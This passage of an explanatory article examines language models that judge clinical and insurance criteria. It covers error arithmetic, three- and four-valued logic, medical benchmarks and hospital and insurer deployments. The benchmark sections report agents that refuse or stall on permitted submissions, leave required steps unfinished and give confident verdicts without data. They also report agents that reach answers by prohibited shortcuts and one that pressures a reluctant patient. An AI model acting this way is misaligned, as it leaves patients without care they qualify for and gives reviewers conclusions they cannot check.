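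Errors also tend to recur when the same model repeats a task. *PhysicianBench* has 100 tasks adapted from real cases in which a primary care physician consulted a specialist. GPT-5.5 completed 46% of them on a single attempt. If its failures were random, it would have completed about 10% of the tasks on all three of three attempts, but it completed 28%. It therefore succeeded consistently on some tasks and failed consistently on others. The tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average, covering retrieval, reasoning, actions and written notes. If a task succeeds only when every checkpoint does, and errors are independent, a model that passes each checkpoint about 89% of the time would complete only 46% of tasks.

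### Which errors change the decision

In a policy that requires all ten criteria, a patient who meets them all gets the right decision only if all ten judgements are right. A patient who fails one criterion gets the wrong decision only if the system misjudges that criterion and judges the other nine correctly. With 95% accuracy, independent errors and only two possible labels, "met" and "not met", the results are very uneven:

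| Patient | Chance of the right decision |
|---|---|
| Meets all ten criteria | 60% |
| Fails one | 97% |
| Fails three | More than 99.9% |

Almost all the errors affect patients who qualify. This system would look excellent on a test set of mostly unqualified patients, even though it would wrongly refuse treatment to 40% of those who qualify.

Adding alternative criteria makes wrong approvals more likely, whereas adding required ones makes wrong refusals more likely. If either of two criteria is enough, a patient who meets neither is correctly refused only when both judgements are right, which happens about 90% of the time. A patient who meets both is wrongly refused only when both judgements are wrong, which happens 0.25% of the time.

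### Three decisions on one chart

The invented chart shows how much depends on the treatment of doubtful entries. Suppose the notes confirm that the patient has type 2 diabetes and the insurer counts the 90 days back from the request, so A and B are met. Three careful reviewers could still reach three different decisions:

| Reviewer | C1: metformin | C2: eGFR below 30 | D: no thyroid cancer | Decision |
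|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the medication list and reads silence as "no" | Met | Not met | Met | Approve |
| Trusts the note and reads the missing eGFR as normal | Not met | Not met | Met | Refuse |
| Trusts the note and keeps the unknowns | Not met | Unknown | Unknown | Ask for more information |

The first two reviewers treat silence the same way and disagree only about metformin, so changing the rule about which source to believe is enough to turn an approval into a refusal. Neither decision letter would necessarily mention that rule. The first would cite an active order, and the second would cite a failure to meet C.

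The third reviewer can identify what would settle the case. If a blood test shows an eGFR below 30, C is met without metformin, and the decision depends on D. If the result is 30 or higher, C fails, and the insurer can refuse the drug without knowing the patient's thyroid history. The insurer should still ask about both at once, because a second round of questions would delay treatment further. If its policy requires only "no documented history" of the cancer, only the blood test result is missing.

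### Logic with unknown values

A program can reach the third reviewer's answer with three-valued logic. CQL, the rule language for clinical criteria, uses the values true, false and null, where null stands for "unknown". HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Specification* describes this kind of logic as a way to reason when information is missing. These are the results for two criteria, X and Y, taken from HL7's official tests:

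| X | Y | X and Y | X or Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| False | Unknown | False | Unknown |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

One false criterion is enough to make an "and" false, and one true criterion is enough to make an "or" true, whatever the unknown turns out to be. For the third reviewer, the diabetes policy becomes

$$\text{true} \land \text{true} \land (\text{false} \lor \text{unknown}) \land \text{unknown} = \text{unknown}$$

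If the patient's HbA1c had been 7.1%, B and therefore the whole expression would be false, so the insurer would have no reason to order a blood test.

The operator "implies" handles criteria that apply only to some patients. Suppose a policy requires a negative pregnancy test from anyone who could be pregnant. For a patient who couldn't be pregnant, such as a 70-year-old man, "could be pregnant implies negative test" is true even if the test result is unknown. Without this operator, a program might request the test anyway.

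Three-valued logic works only if missing information is passed to it as unknown. In CQL, a test for whether any matching entry exists returns false for an empty list, so the developer needs a separate rule that returns null when the search didn't cover the relevant records.

The logic can also return "unknown" when the answer is certain. Suppose an insurer covers a low dose of a drug if the eGFR is below 30 and a standard dose otherwise. Every patient therefore qualifies for one of the two doses. But if the eGFR is missing, "eGFR below 30" is unknown, its opposite is also unknown, and "unknown or unknown" is unknown. A program can catch such cases by trying every possible value of the missing facts and checking whether the answer changes, much as the highest and lowest possible CHADS₂ scores can determine a patient's stroke risk. Five unknown yes/no facts have only 32 combinations.

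### Conflict as a fourth value

Three-valued logic has no separate value for conflicting evidence. Cuturrufo and colleagues include one in PatientFlowSynth, following a four-valued logic that the philosopher Nuel Belnap published in 1977. They give each claim two bits: *s* is 1 if the record has supporting evidence, and *r* is 1 if it has refuting evidence. Both bits are 1 when the evidence conflicts and 0 when it is insufficient.

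To judge whether all the claims hold, the benchmark requires supporting evidence for every claim, while refuting evidence for any one claim counts against the whole:

$$s_{\text{all}} = \bigwedge_i s_i \qquad\qquad r_{\text{all}} = \bigvee_i r_i$$

The two resulting bits give the overall state in the same way.

PatientFlowSynth needs only this rule, because its tasks ask whether all the claims hold. The diabetes policy also needs an "or", and the natural extension, which isn't part of the benchmark, is to swap the two operations:

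$$s_{\text{any}} = \bigvee_i s_i \qquad\qquad r_{\text{any}} = \bigwedge_i r_i$$

Here are the mixed cases, next to three-valued logic with both conflicting and insufficient evidence treated as unknown:

| First claim | Second claim | "And", two bits | "And", three values | "Or", two bits | "Or", three values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | Supported | Conflicting | Unknown | Supported | True |
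| Conflicting | Refuted | Refuted | False | Conflicting | Unknown |
| Insufficient | Supported | Insufficient | Unknown | Supported | True |
| Insufficient | Refuted | Refuted | False | Insufficient | Unknown |
| Conflicting | Insufficient | **Refuted** | **Unknown** | **Supported** | **Unknown** |

The two systems give different results only in the last row, which describes the invented chart. If the reviewer treats the metformin order and the note as a true conflict, C1 is conflicting, and C2 has insufficient evidence. The two-bit rule then labels C as supported. If the insurer accepts "no documented history" for D, the program approves the drug because of a disputed order and a missing blood test.

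This happens because the bits record only whether each side has any evidence. Evidence for either option supports an "or" criterion, but refuting it takes evidence against both. The chart has no evidence against a low eGFR, so the note about stopping metformin no longer counts.

The published "and" rule has the opposite problem. It labels a pair of claims "refuted" when the evidence for one is conflicting and the evidence for the other is insufficient, so an insurer that followed the rule would deny a request when the record had settled neither criterion. This affects two of the 16 combinations in PatientFlowSynth's two-claim tasks, but not the benchmark's main experiment, in which the second claim was always supported.

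The two-bit rule summarizes evidence consistently, but it is a poor basis for approving or denying treatment. A safer design treats conflicting evidence as unknown when computing the decision, but still reports to the physician which of the four states applies. This distinction is useful because conflicting evidence requires someone to check a disputed entry, while insufficient evidence requires a test or another hospital's records.

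### Audit questions with four possible verdicts

*CliniCARE-Bench*, from August 2026, tests whether agents can review a chart and reach a decision like these. It applies each of 25 audit questions written by clinicians to 30 patients from MIMIC, for a total of 750 cases. The agent searches the patient's structured data and notes, reads the relevant policies and returns one of four verdicts: yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because the case is medically ambiguous.

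One of the questions is whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The answer depends on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail:

| Verdict | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| Yes | A baseline, and at least one result after the scan that is 0.3 mg/dL or 50% above it |
| No | A baseline, and at least two results after the scan, none of them that high |
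| Lack of data | No usable baseline, or too few results after the scan |
| Medically ambiguous | For example, the patient is on dialysis, so the thresholds don't apply |

A single high result proves the injury, but a single normal one doesn't rule it out. Many guideline criteria have the same asymmetry, and a rule that checks only whether the latest value is above a threshold would miss it.

The researchers tested 16 systems, each a model combined with software that runs it as an agent. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. These are six of the systems, including the best and the worst:

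| Model | Correct verdict | Correct, with no prohibited shortcut | Over-commitment | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 10.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% | 64.8% | 42.0% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 21.3% | 11.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3% | 53.1% | 46.0% | 14.0% |

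The third column leaves out correct verdicts that an agent reached by a method the clinicians had prohibited, such as relying on a billing code alone or treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. Across the 16 systems, this lowered the score by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the most. It reached about one in five of its correct verdicts by such a shortcut. For an insurer that has to justify a denial, this column matters more than raw accuracy. However, a language model judged the shortcuts, and five such judges disagreed noticeably on 16% of the grading criteria when the researchers compared them.

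Over-commitment is the share of indeterminate cases in which the system gave a definite answer. Over-abstention is the share of definite cases in which it declined to give one. All 16 systems over-committed at a higher rate (21.3% to 55.3%) than they over-abstained (7.3% to 16.5%). The rates are consistent with about 150 indeterminate cases and 600 definite ones, so the error counts are closer together than the rates. GPT-5.5 over-committed about 58 times and over-abstained about 46 times, while Claude Opus 5 over-committed about 48 times and over-abstained about 63 times. When the systems answered "lack of data", they were right only 46% to 67% of the time. Making them more cautious would therefore send many more definite cases to human reviewers unless they also got better at recognizing indeterminate ones.

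In one case of over-commitment, a patient with cirrhosis came to the hospital with fluid in the abdomen and confusion caused by liver failure. An infection of the fluid can trigger such confusion, but the record has no test of the fluid, so the reference verdict is lack of data. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer, with stated confidence of 78% to 100%. Seven of them answered that the patient had no infection. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that the test was missing but still answered "no". The three systems that gave the right verdict documented none of the steps the clinicians required, so a reviewer couldn't have checked whether their reasoning was sound.

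Running the agent again would not have exposed most such errors. When five systems attempted each of 148 cases three times, each system gave the same wrong verdict all three times in 13.5% to 20.9% of cases. Raising the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 from low to high used 72% more output tokens but increased accuracy only from 71.6% to 72.3%.

The scores need some allowance for doubtful reference verdicts. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) produced the verdicts by majority vote, using the clinicians' full criteria, and clinicians decided the 11 cases in which all three models disagreed. In a sample, a clinician agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts and with 18 of the 24 that split two to one. If those rates hold for the whole benchmark, about 6% of the verdicts are wrong, which explains only part of the gap between 76% and 100%. But the clinicians read the models'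 reports instead of searching the records themselves, so they could have missed an entry that all three models missed. Two clinicians agreed on 80% of the 25 cases they both reviewed, so human reviewers would also fall well short of 100% on this test.

GPT-5.5, which came first, may have had a small advantage because it helped produce the reference verdicts. The tested systems saw the question but not the full criteria behind the verdicts. PatientFlowSynth's experiments showed how much unstated conventions can hurt a model's performance, and they may explain some of the errors here too. The models date from the summer of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

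### Misapplied criteria and unfinished work

At a real insurer, a reviewer also has to find the right policy, fill in forms, pass the case to a physician and send a letter. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) simulates this work with 20 healthcare applications, fictional patients and a handbook of 1,290 documents. Its 75 tasks are split equally among three kinds of work: preparing prior authorization requests for a clinic, reviewing requests for an insurer, and care management, in which a nurse contacts patients and plans their care.

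The best of 30 combinations of model and agent software, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, completed 28.0% of the tasks overall and 41.3% of the insurer reviews. One healthcare worker tried 15 of the tasks and completed 13. Both failures involved interpreting a policy.

The low scores combine two very different problems, and the counts of failures make it possible to separate them:

| Reason for failure | All tasks | Insurer reviews | Clinic requests |
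|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong clinical or procedural judgement, despite having the facts | 35.4% | 31.0% | 23.7% |
| Misread the text of a criterion | 13.2% | 16.5% | 18.5% |
| Never completed a required step | 23.3% | 21.6% | 27.9% |
| Ran out of time, looped or refused to act | 15.6% | 10.7% | 21.4% |
| Faulty tool call | 10.7% | 18.2% | 7.5% |
| Other | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The first two rows are errors of judgement and account for nearly half of the failures. An agent misreads a criterion if it takes "at least 90 days" to mean "at least 60", and misapplies it if it understands the 90 days but counts an order as proof that the patient took the drug. The first row also includes other mistakes, such as pressuring a reluctant patient into joining a care program, so 35.4% is an upper limit for misapplied criteria. The combined share is more reliable than either row alone because the boundary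 between them is uncertain. For most failures, a program assigned the label by searching for words such as "policy" or "wording" in a summary that another model had written.

The remaining rows are mainly workflow failures, which show little about whether a model can judge a criterion. In one case, an agent preparing a request for shoulder surgery had found every fact the form required, but it submitted empty answers, recommended "next steps" and stopped. Ordinary software could fill in such a form, or refuse to close the case until the agent did.

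But fixing the workflow would not be enough. Across all 30 combinations, insurer reviews produced 419 successes and 871 errors of judgement, so even without the other failures, only about a third of the reviews would have been right.

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 with parts of the handbook removed. Removing the chapters on how the insurer's work is done reduced the model's success on insurer reviews from 32.0% to 17.3%, but removing the library of medical policies made little difference. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, withholding the policy documents had no clear effect on the accuracy of any of the five systems tested. A likely explanation is that models learned many published clinical standards in training, but not an insurer's internal procedures.

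The handbook could also make an agent too cautious. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on clinic requests with both parts of the handbook removed than with only one removed. Chen and colleagues found that with part of the handbook available, the model kept checking and then refused to submit when unsure, but without any handbook it submitted a request that passed. This is a weak argument for removing the rules, because an agent that checks less will also submit more requests that it shouldn't.

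The agents did much worse when the work became longer. When one GPT-5.5 agent prepared requests and another reviewed them, they completed none of 23 cases from start to finish, and 18 cases never reached the final physician's decision. Average success fell to 3.8% when agents had to work through 25 cases in one session. An insurer can avoid this second problem by starting a new session for each patient.

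These figures depend somewhat on which model graded the work. The best combination's score fell from 28.0% to 21.8% when a different model regraded it. Newer models have since replaced all the ones the agents used.

### Screening patients for trials, criterion by criterion

Clinical trials provide a cleaner test of the judgements themselves, because researchers have published labels for individual criteria. TrialGPT, a 2024 system, judged each criterion separately, explained its answer and cited the relevant sentences in the patient's notes. Its developers also released 1,015 labeled pairs of patients and criteria, which later studies have used.

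*Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (He, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) compares two inexpensive models on those pairs and on two sets of questions based on MIMIC notes. JEV assigns a probability to each permitted answer, such as "met", "not met" or "insufficient", instead of writing text. Qwen Flash is an ordinary language model restricted to the same answers. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones. "Recall" is the share of truly insufficient cases that the model identified.

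| Test set | Macro-F1, JEV | Macro-F1, Qwen Flash | Recall of "insufficient", JEV | Recall of "insufficient", Qwen Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT | 65.2% | 66.0% | 67.5% | 49.0% |
| MIMIC-III questions | 76.8% | 53.4% | 56.3% | 9.9% |
| MIMIC-IV questions | 80.7% | 81.4% | 96.7% | 83.3% |

Most of the large difference in the second row comes from notes that didn't contain enough information to judge a criterion. In those cases, Qwen Flash answered "not met" about 75% of the time. For an exclusion criterion, that answer lets the patient into the trial. JEV identified more of these gaps, but on the TrialGPT pairs it also labeled 80 of 495 settled criteria as insufficient, compared with 25 for Qwen Flash. A false gap like this would usually take up only a few minutes of a coordinator's time.

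JEV's probabilities are only a rough guide to which answers need checking. On the TrialGPT pairs, 10% of the answers it rated at least 90% probable were wrong. In one MIMIC case, it counted an abnormal platelet result as evidence of a bleeding disorder, although a later passage described the result as probably wrong.

The models did no worse when they judged all of a patient's criteria in one request. Qwen Flash gave slightly more correct answers this way on every test set, and JEV's accuracy barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring for hospitals that want to read each chart only once, though the TrialGPT patients are mostly short synthetic summaries.

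Single judgements are still far too inaccurate for automatic screening. On the TrialGPT pairs, Qwen Flash was right 74.9% of the time, and each combination of patient and trial had about nine criteria. If its errors were independent, it would get all nine right only about 7% of the time. He and colleagues therefore propose JEV only for a first pass that a clinician checks. Many of the errors wouldn't change who is eligible, though, since one failed criterion is enough to exclude a patient. Both models are much cheaper than the leading ones, which would probably score higher.

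### Systems in use

Hospitals and insurers already use such tools, but nobody appears to have published a study measuring the wrong decisions or harm that result when a language model checks criteria in daily work. Most of the available evidence covers testing before use and rules for oversight.

The most detailed hospital account comes from Duke Health in North Carolina, which launched a tool on January 12, 2026 for staff who prepare prior authorization requests. A language model checks the patient's chart against the insurer's criteria for one of a few expensive drugs. If the patient meets the criteria, the model drafts a cover letter and lists the records to attach. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that in tests on 83 past cases involving three drugs, the model made 7 errors on 970 criteria and got the overall status of every case right.

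That is an error rate of 0.7%, far below those in the benchmarks. The seven errors concerned supporting documentation, not the final status, and at least 76 cases had none. But whenever the model got a criterion wrong, the team refined the prompt or added source data and tested it again. The score therefore shows how well the tool fits cases that its developers had already studied. It is still good evidence that a team can get most criteria right by working on one drug and one policy at a time, a much narrower task than those in the benchmarks.

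Duke is tracking denials, appeals and staff time, but its April account gives no results for these. If the tool wrongly indicates that a patient doesn't meet the criteria, the error would be hard to find in such figures. The tool tells the staff member to stop in these cases, so nobody may send a request, and there would then be no denial to count or appeal.

On the insurers' side, the main source is *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. The states and insurers it interviewed let some tools approve requests without human review but said a person reviews every denial. The commission wants regulators to make human review of denials an explicit requirement, because no federal rule on Medicaid prior authorization specifically addresses automation. It also found that federal and state officials know little about how insurers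 use these tools or how the tools affect patients.

Sending denials to a person makes sense because errors add up across required criteria, so a policy with many of them produces far more wrong refusals than wrong approvals. But a busy reviewer may just accept the tool's recommendation, and nobody checks the approvals. In the invented chart, a tool that trusted the medication list and treated missing information as a "no" would approve the drug, and no human reviewer would see the patient's thyroid history.

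MACPAC also cites a Senate investigation of a Medicare Advantage plan whose denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the plan was introducing automation. The timing is concerning, but it doesn't prove that automation caused the rise or that the extra denials were wrong. The rise also predates current language models.

Insurers and their suppliers have the data for better studies. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, evaluated their company's software on 7,166 human-reviewed cases covering 27 guidelines. They propose comparing demographic groups by error rate instead of approval rate, because some medical criteria legitimately differ between groups. This is a sensible test of fairness, but error rates can be equal across groups and still be high.

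The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which develops standards for medical AI, has proposed measures for tools that match records to insurers' criteria. Its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends tracking how often appeals overturn denials, before and after an insurer introduces a tool, and retesting the tool whenever a policy changes. The overturn rate is useful but incomplete, because it leaves out wrong approvals and patients who never appeal. Some appeals also succeed only because the physician sends new information.

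Two of CHAI's suggested thresholds look too lenient for this task. The framework accepts a tool that covers at least 90% of a policy's objective criteria, so a tool could omit one criterion in ten. If it omits the thyroid criterion, every patient passes that criterion. The framework also suggests scoring each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, multiplying the three scores and keeping the result below 100. A failure that scores 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 4 for difficulty of detection comes to 80, so a rare error that could kill a patient would be acceptable. An insurer could avoid this by setting a separate limit for the most severe failures, however rare.
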